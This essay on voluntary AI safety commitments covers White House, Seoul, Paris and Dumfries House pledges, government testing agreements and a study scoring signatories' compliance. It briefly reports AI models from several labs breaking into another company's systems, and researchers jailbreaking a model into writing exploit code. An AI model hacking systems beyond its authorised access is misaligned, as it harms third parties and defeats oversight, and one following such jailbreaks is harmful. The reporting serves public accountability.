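When the first seven companies signed in July 2023, Biden called their commitments "real" and "concrete" but added that the country would also need new laws and oversight. The White House announced in its fact sheet that it had "secured" the commitments and that the companies had chosen to undertake them immediately. Officials gave this credit on the first day, before any company had time to do anything new.

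After months of meetings, the administration was already listening to the companies. In May, according to the technology site TechYes, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others had also agreed to let people evaluate their language models publicly at that year's Def Con hacker conference. Unlike the July commitments, that promise had a set date and place, so anyone at the conference could see whether the companies kept it.

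The White House repeated the number of signatories in later announcements. The fact sheet for Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI cited the work that had led to voluntary commitments from 15 leading companies. When Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024, the White House described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" and reported on federal agencies' progress, but not on what the first 15 companies had done under their commitments.

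The October order gave signatories no special treatment. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government its training plans, its security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests. These duties overlapped heavily with the July commitments, but they depended on the amount of computation used in training, so they applied whether or not a company had signed.

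Signatories did receive other things during this period, but few of them depended on signing.

| What officials gave | Who received it | Did a company have to sign? | Did it have to show results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public credit in White House announcements, from July 2023 | The 16 signatories | Yes | No |
| A seat at Senator Schumer's first closed forum on AI, September 2023 | The heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and also Elon Musk, whose company xAI had not signed | No | No |
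| A part in helping the government write testing guidelines, February 2024 | More than 200 organisations, including universities and nonprofits | No | No |
| A seat on the Department of Homeland Security's AI board, April 2024 | The heads of several signatories, and also of Cisco, AMD and Delta Air Lines, which had not signed | No | No |
| A testing agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute, August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not as a stated condition | No, but it allowed officials to test models |

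The Homeland Security board is the clearest example of how little signing counted. Meta had signed the commitments but was left off because the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, did not want social media companies on the board. Companies mostly got these seats because they were large or important to the subject. Most of the leading developers had signed, so the guest lists alone could easily have given the impression that signing had earned the invitations.

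The testing agreements were more useful to officials than the July commitments because they allowed government researchers to examine a model themselves. A company could sign the commitments without giving officials access to anything.

Members of Congress mostly treated the commitments as a first step. Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had launched his own plan for AI legislation about a month before the July announcement. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the White House that summer, asking it to get the companies to extend their promises to less capable models, which people could also misuse. Most of the press had missed this limit on the commitments' scope. Warner also wanted new commitments against particular harms, such as the creation of intimate images without consent, but the White House had no better means of checking new promises than the old ones.

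### What happened to the commitments in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That ended the reporting duties but not the 2023 commitments, because those were the companies' own promises and were meant to last until regulation replaced them. However, the new administration had shown no interest in holding the companies to those commitments.

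In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed several of its White House commitments from its website. According to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, they included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal was unintentional. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote, as reported by People of Color in Tech (2025).

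The page is still a poor guide to the commitments' status. Anthropic updated it in July 2026, and its entries on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting list the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and other related pledges. None of those entries lists the White House commitments, though several describe work that the 2023 text asked for, such as bug bounties, outside red-teaming and a public report on each new family of models. A company can stop advertising a promise and keep doing the work, so adding or deleting a line on a website is weak evidence of how careful the company is.

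The testing agreements survived the change of government better than the commitments did. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit its own priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none so that evaluators can see what the models are capable of.

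Signing in 2023 again made no visible difference. xAI, which had never signed the White House commitments, got the same kind of agreement as Google and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign. All three agreements were announced on the same day.

### A voluntary review that the public cannot read

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a new voluntary arrangement (White House, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had invited leading AI executives to a signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

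Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two then choose together which partners get it early. The order states that none of this authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

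The review is narrower than the 2023 commitments because it tests only cyber capabilities, but it is more demanding because it gives officials access to the model before release. Law firms doubted that companies would feel free to decline. Steptoe advised that participation was voluntary but came with incentives. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq suggested that it might be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that declined risked national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

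Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", while OpenAI published a paper the same day asking for a binding national framework with mandatory testing of the most powerful models, as The Decoder reported.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. The order classifies the testing process but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" the framework to everyone. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

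What the public knows about the rulebook comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either term. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Companies are to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and the government is to hold them in high-security environments.

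Companies agreed to this arrangement at a White House meeting on 4 August. Nolan named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, added Microsoft and some smaller companies. All six had signed the 2023 commitments, but they are also among the largest companies in the industry, and their size is a simpler explanation for the invitations.

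Recent conduct does not seem to have decided who was invited either. OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic had then confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. Meta disclosed one by its models that same week.

Some of the companies may also have helped write the terms. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, but Semafor's sources said that these three companies and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. If Politico is right, three leading developers had a say in the terms and smaller competitors did not. Semafor also pointed out that a company that officials had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to a review whose terms it could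 not read.

Agreeing to this framework is a weaker sign of credibility than signing the 2023 text, because outsiders cannot compare a company's conduct with a document they have never seen. Officials who run the reviews will learn a good deal about participating companies, but a legislator or a customer will learn only that a company agreed.

### The disputes with Anthropic

Anthropic had the worst relations with the Trump administration of any leading American developer, despite its record of signing safety commitments. It signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and promised more specific plans within weeks, according to The Verge Today. It published the first version of its safety framework that September, then signed the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code. It had also let the government test its models since 2024.

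The dispute became public in October 2025, when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to get rules that suited it. 404 Media reported that Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark had urged people to take AI's risks seriously. In a post covered by Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company agreed with the administration in "key areas of AI policy" and denied that its models were unusually biased politically. Sacks was objecting to Anthropic's calls for regulation, not to its voluntary commitments.

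A dispute with the Pentagon was more damaging. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) dates the designation to March 2026. Anthropic challenged it in court. A newsletter item, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, cited legal analysis that the government had designed the label for foreign adversaries, not contract disputes, and noted that no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had received it.

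The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for keeping to limits the company had set for itself, not for breaking a White House commitment, since none of the eight covers military use. An official who valued restraint might have counted those limits in the company's favour.

#### What the June 2026 directive did

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

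On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either of two models. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

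Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export-control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology, not the use of a model. The order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory approval only under its own provisions, and ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to achieve something similar to compulsory approval.

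#### Why the government issued it

The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics. Most of what is known about the reason therefore comes from the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Bove reported that the administration said it feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, so the two sides agree on the broad reason.

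They disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Those were the company's own tests, and it had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers, who tested both the old and the new safeguards, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", a statement the Commerce Department could easily have contradicted.

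Hostility might explain why a modest finding drew a drastic response. The Pentagon had already singled the company out, and according to Bove, Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, which weakens the case that hostility alone explains the response. OpenAI limited access on 26 June after talks with the administration, then released the model on 9 July. If Politico's account is right, the clearest difference between the two cases is that OpenAI complied with an informal request, having just seen what could happen to a company that didn't.

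Anthropic's signatures and cooperation did not protect it from losing its newest products three days after it released them. It had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, which is close to what the new voluntary review involves. When it defended itself, it cited thousands of hours of testing but not the 2023 commitments.

#### How Anthropic got its models back

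The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

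Anthropic also made new commitments to the government: early access to models that advance national security capabilities, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Officials could test the repair but could not yet judge these promises, and without the terms of the settlement, outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. This is still the clearest case in either administration of a company getting something back after officials had examined its work.

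Relations had improved enough by the end of September for Anthropic to join a new White House accord, alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its earlier signatures probably had little to do with that. Bove pointed to more immediate reasons for Anthropic to make peace, including its federal contracts and planned stock market listing.

Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators objected to how the administration had handled this in a letter published by Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but argued that secret and unpredictable standards would push customers towards Chinese models. They asked how the administration would treat developers with comparable capabilities consistently, and what legal authority it had to use the prospect of export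 controls to seek changes to a model. In 2023 Warner had asked the White House to get more promises from the companies. The 2026 letter asks for a framework set out in law and does not mention the 2023 commitments.

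## Why do summit hosts announce how many companies have signed?

The host of an international summit has the world's attention for a day or two and needs a result to announce, whereas the White House could contact the companies it had signed up at any time. Since 2024, several hosts have announced a list of signatories, usually with a count. The clearest example is the Seoul summit of May 2024.

### Sixteen companies in Seoul

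The UK government published its press release on 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day. The headline called the agreement a "historic first" and named four regions the companies came from. The number 16 appears four times before the first quotation from a minister. The government wrote that Britain and South Korea had "secured commitment from 16 global AI tech companies to a set of safety outcomes". The word "outcomes" overstated the agreement, because most of what the companies had agreed to do lay in the future. Their main duty was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, nine months later.

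Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the agreement a world first because its signatories came "from so many different parts of the globe". He said the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also spoke of "better representation across the globe".

Nine of the 16 companies were American. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had two each, and Canada, France and China had one each. The government's claim to have signed up Europe therefore depended on Mistral AI alone, and its claim to have signed up China on Zhipu.ai alone. The release mentions Zhipu and the Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute before the full list, and so before Google and OpenAI. In 2026 the *AI Safety Index* recorded that neither Mistral nor Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had published the framework that was the main thing signatories had promised.

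The companies got publicity out of the announcement too. Below the ministers' remarks, the government printed statements from 22 supporters, 13 of whom represented signatories. Mistral, Naver and Samsung were the only signatories without a statement. Some companies used theirs to promote their own work. Nick Clegg of Meta mentioned the launch of Llama 3, the company's latest open model, and Michael Sellitto described Anthropic as "a safety-focused organization". These statements appeared on a government website on the day the companies signed, before anyone could have checked whether they kept their commitments.

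The government announced the number as the talks were starting, so the talks can't have produced it. Officials had settled the list beforehand.

### What the number left out

The government presented the Seoul list as an "expanded" version of the list from the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Eight companies made an agreement there, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one, and all eight signed again in Seoul. The increase from eight companies to 16 looks like steady progress.

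But the two groups had agreed to different things, which the totals don't show. Under the Bletchley arrangement, as Out-Law News described it, government agencies in ten countries and the EU would test the companies' next models before and after release. In Seoul the companies promised to set their own thresholds and publish them. The Seoul text is more detailed but doesn't commit them to testing by governments.

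Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments in 2023. The gain was the other seven, which had signed nothing similar in Washington: G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.

A total also doesn't show which companies are missing. Apple, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not among the 16, and Nvidia joined only later. The government wrote that the 16 "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world", but few Chinese readers would have accepted that, because only one of the 16 companies was Chinese.

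### A count is ready on the day

A host can count signatures immediately and at almost no cost. Checking whether the companies kept their promises takes months, money and expert staff, and the results may be embarrassing. If a government announces 16 signatories and later reports that several did nothing, its achievement looks smaller, and it may find the next group of companies harder to recruit.

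The leaders who announce the list of signatories are often out of power by the time anyone can judge compliance. Sunak called a general election the day after the Seoul announcement and lost it in July. In December, South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had co-chaired the leaders' session with Sunak. So neither leader was in a position to ask for the companies' frameworks when they fell due in February 2025.

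Responsibility had passed to France, which had other priorities. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI, and *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a marked shift from safety towards adoption. The frameworks were due by the French summit, so it was the natural place to ask who had written one. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the organisations taking part hurriedly arranged presentations on the companies' frameworks offsite, in hotels around Paris. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that the French were supposed to build on the Seoul promises and "ignored them entirely".

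A new host has reasons not to report on commitments made at an earlier summit. If France had reported on the Seoul commitments and the companies had done well, Britain and South Korea would have received the credit. Reporting on them would also have taken up time in a programme meant to attract investment. Macron's announcement of €109 billion in private investment in French AI made a better headline.

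The official record of the Seoul commitments also focuses on who signed. The change log on the UK government's web page for them has two entries, one for publication in May 2024 and one for the addition of more organisations on 7 February 2025. These were the four companies that brought the total to 20. The companies' main promise fell due when the French summit opened three days later. By then, the only official update was that more companies had made the promise, and the log contains nothing on whether any had kept it. It's also unclear what the deadline meant for companies that had joined that week.

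### What the Seoul list achieved

There is still a good case for the Seoul announcement. A government that can't compel foreign companies has to persuade them, and a public list helps because a large developer may not want to explain its absence. A company in Abu Dhabi or Beijing had little reason to care about promises made to the White House. At the summit, companies from six countries accepted the same text, and four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese.

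The signatories also had a deadline, the French summit, for publishing a safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments did not prompt those. But several other large signatories published their first in the days around the French summit, though they could have done so months earlier. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Some of these frameworks would perhaps not exist otherwise, and outsiders can now read and criticise them.

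Independent supporters made a similar argument on the day. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, expected the commitments to help the public "judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". Beth Barnes, whose nonprofit METR tests advanced models, was pleased that companies had agreed to set out "red lines". Neither treated a signature as proof of safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for long-term AI research in China, wanted people to support the commitments in action as well as in principle.

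This is a strong defence of the deadline and the published document, but a weaker one of the count. Britain could have announced the same text and date without calling 16 signatures a historic first, though it might then have attracted fewer companies. Most of the later announcements kept the names and dropped the deadline, which makes them a useful test of this defence.

### Six announcements compared

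| Announcement and host | Date | Number | Words used | Who stayed out | Official report on fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election accord, Munich Security Conference | 16 February 2024 | 20 companies | "Tech Accord" | Midjourney, among others | The accord did not provide for one |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, UK and South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | "Historic first" | Apple, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | None in the official page's log of changes |
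| AI Action Summit statement, France | 10–11 February 2025 | 57 or 62 states and other bodies | "Inclusive and sustainable" | US, UK | None known |
| Company commitments, India AI Impact Summit | February 2026 | A group of global and Indian developers | "Frontier AI Impact Commitments" | Unclear | None known |
| Paris Call, France | 9 November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 states, or 9 and 9 | "Commitments from all" (Macron, in French) | Google, Meta, US, China | Too early |
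| Dumfries House Principles, convened by King Charles | 4 December 2026 | No agreed list; press reports named at least six companies | "Human-centred" | Impossible to say without a list | Too early |

The Munich accord came three months before Seoul and dealt with the narrower problem of deceptive AI-generated content in the 2024 elections. Its host was a security conference rather than a government. The 20 signatories included social media platforms as well as model developers, and reporters noticed that Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, had not signed. The elections were over within the year, so the promises lapsed at about the time anyone could have assessed them.

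The Indian commitments were less demanding than Seoul's. Companies agreed to share aggregated information on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Both are useful, especially in a country with as many languages as India, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### Paris, February 2025

The French summit's own statement was for governments and international bodies, not companies, but it still shows how little a total can mean. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green gave the number of signatories as 57. A statement by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, in the Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, put it at 62. Late signatures may explain the difference. In a Reuters report by Pineau, Kar-Gupta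 and MacAskill, the Élysée, the French president's office, said more countries could sign in the hours after the event.

Reporters Without Borders pointed out that the Paris statement had 32 more signatories than the Bletchley declaration. But some of the most important Bletchley signatories were missing. The United States and Britain both declined to sign, and Britain said it would only join initiatives in its national interest. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* reports that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines also signed at Bletchley but not in Paris. At least six of Bletchley's 28 countries were therefore missing, even though the list had roughly doubled.

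Commitments tend to get weaker as the list of signatories gets longer. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft a text, looking for the smallest common denominator "often leads to a very weak statement, or even platitudes". The same applies to companies, since a host can get more signatures by asking for less. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the statement's move away from existential threats, however, so not everyone saw the text as a retreat.

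### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a meeting on the safety of advanced AI, partly by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that he had brought together about 50 participants and obtained commitments from all of them. Only ten companies and six countries had signed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

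The official lists did not agree with one another. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names these signatories:

- States: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- Civil society: four research and policy groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero.

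Canada added that the statement "remains open to new endorsements". A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, including new signatories Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, was no longer listed, and no explanation was given. Both governments dated the signing 9 November.

The wording also differed. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include "verification" among the areas where the signatories urgently want results. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management but not verification, though it may be an earlier draft. Even so, on the day of the announcement two governments published different accounts of whether the signatories had stressed verification.

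Half of the ten companies had already signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Paris Call praises the Seoul commitments as groundwork for cooperation but doesn't mention whether the companies kept them. Mistral could therefore join a second list without having to account for its record on the first. The five newcomers include Synthesia, which makes video with AI presenters, and Hugging Face, which is best known for hosting other people's models. Promises about frontier models require little of such companies. A count of ten gives Synthesia the same weight as OpenAI and doesn't show that Google, one of the three strongest developers in the world, is absent.

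France had also passed up an earlier chance to sign. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France was not among them. The Paris Call cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is almost certainly the same document. France may have objected to the wording, but a government about to host its own announcement also has less reason to sign someone else's.

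### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit, criticised the Paris Call as too weak, and Stanciuc's report notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had made the general argument earlier in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), whose title plays on the themes of the Indian summit. It expects companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It wants an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could agree on red lines and check that companies respect them.

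Neither the Élysée nor any signatory appears to have replied publicly, so the best available answer is the text itself. Parts of it are more specific than critics might expect. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, whereas many earlier pledges dealt mainly with release. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them, whose existence anyone could check.

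Most of the rest of the declaration supports CeSIA's assessment. It commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Companies must already obey any such standards that are law, and there is nothing to comply with in countries that have none. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little outside testing can carry on as before. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. On incident reporting, the signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

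Unlike the Seoul text, the Paris Call has no deadline, and nobody is assigned to follow up. A company that has built nothing by next November can say the work is still in progress.

### The Dumfries House Principles, December 2026

Reporters will supply signatories even when a host doesn't, as the latest example shows. On 4 December 2026 King Charles launched ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, after gathering technology leaders in September at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, with humans responsible for the most consequential decisions. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises the organisers' position that the principles are "not intended to prescribe a regulatory system".

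The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions between leaders, published the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, according to the venue's own announcement (D'Cruz, 2026, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*). The British government didn't issue them, though its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attended the September meeting. The trade publication IAPP still credited the country in its headline, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. In that article, LaCasse cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and writes that it was unclear whether the principles were binding.

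A summit may have no signatories to count. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026), on the small technology site Paktechstan, reported that the summit's principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. It said people from the companies agreed the text with others from government, universities and charities. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) also describes companies that helped to draw up the principles. Both headlines give the number of principles because there was no official total of companies to report.

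Helping to write a text does not commit a company to following it. An employee can contribute to a discussion without binding the employer, and a company can attend in order to soften the wording. The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the drafting, but did not identify who had objected to what. If Faisal is right, an official who has read only that Google and OpenAI were "signatories" would think they had promised to follow the text, though neither has formally done so.

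## Have the signing companies done what they promised?

Signatories have kept some of their promises and not others, and for many promises nobody outside the company can tell. Almost all the evidence comes from universities and nonprofits. The American, British and South Korean governments, which collected the White House and Seoul signatures, do not appear to have published an assessment of any company's compliance.

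### Scoring the White House commitments

The fullest test came in 2025, two years after the first companies signed. Wang and colleagues turned 30 phrases from the White House text into yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside tests, so each company's score depended on what it chose to disclose.

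Two of the researchers separately scored whether the company had kept its word in each case, and had to cite a source for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%, but the published paper's abstract gives 54%, and an earlier version by Wang and colleagues gave 52%.

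In the July 2023 text, companies promise to "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments. The researchers scored a company as meeting the indicator "Information sharing with government" only if a public document showed that it had given officials information that was not already public.

Only two of the 16 companies (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing private information with government officials, because their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute let officials test their models. All 16 belonged to a consortium run by the Institute, which earned each a point on a separate indicator for joining a forum, but the researchers found no evidence that companies shared private information with officials there. They did not count selling AI systems to government agencies, testifying to Congress or answering investigators. Meta claimed to have kept the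 promise by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits, but got no credit because the material was public.

Another reader could fairly have scored this differently. A company can "work toward" sharing information for years without sharing any, and arguably still keep the promise. A company that privately warned officials about a dangerous flaw without mentioning it publicly would also have scored zero. Google DeepMind and Microsoft would probably pass today, because they signed testing agreements in May 2026, almost three years after making the promise.

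### Silence counts as failure

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, though the company may still have acted. The study measures disclosed compliance, which can be higher or lower than actual compliance.

The difference matters most for the promise to protect model weights, which had the lowest average score, 17%. Eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe to potential thieves. Others had little to protect because they mostly don't develop models. The promise also covers only unreleased weights, and Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models.

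But secrecy doesn't explain all the zeros. Each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so companies can outline these precautions in public. Anthropic was the only company to disclose a programme for detecting insider threats, though all 16 had promised to have one.

The scoring was generous in other places. The promise to watermark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92.2%, but half the companies made no such models and automatically got full marks. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average score for all the commitments would fall from 53% to about 47%. Companies also got credit for any constructive step, even when their other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents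 detection of child sexual exploitation.

Summaries of the results can easily leave out such caveats. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which experts write for governments, cites a study that found companies showed "the highest commitment" to measures such as watermarking and the lowest to weight security. This is almost certainly the study by Wang and colleagues. The update does not mention that many of the companies with top marks for watermarking had nothing to watermark.

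Companies tended to do best where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had red-teamed their models for every risk the White House listed. No company convinced the researchers that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI.

### Did signing change what companies did?

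Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. So did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that leading developers set up in July 2023 to work on safety. The early signers and the Forum's members are mostly the same companies.

| When the company signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum? | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
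| July 2023 | Yes | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 74.4% |
| July 2023 | No | Inflection | 36.7% |
| September 2023 | No | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | No | Apple | 13.3% |

Inflection is the only early signatory outside the Forum, and it scored below the September group's average. One company proves little, but its score suggests that signing early was not what raised scores. The Forum's members are among the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents, and the White House drew up the commitments with developers like them in mind. Membership also raised scores directly, because the researchers awarded the indicator for sharing information on risks largely on the basis of membership.

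The researchers suspected that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. That seems likely, since reporters noticed in 2023 that the largest companies already did much of what they were promising.

Every company in the study had signed, so the study can't show whether signing changed anyone's conduct. To find out, researchers would need to score similar companies that had not signed, such as xAI and Mistral, or score the signatories as they were in June 2023 and again later. If the signatories had improved more than the others, signing might be part of the reason. OpenAI's score of 83% means that it disclosed a lot, but it might have disclosed just as much without the White House ceremony.

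Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments:

- Commitments should be precise. The text should give a specific goal and state what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it.
- They should be targeted. A company that builds models and a company that sells software based on them should not make identical promises. The researchers point to the White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.
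- The public should be able to verify them. Each signatory could, for instance, publish a report after six months listing what it had done under each promise and what it had changed because of the commitment.

A government could adopt all three without passing a law, though precise, checkable promises would probably attract fewer signatories.

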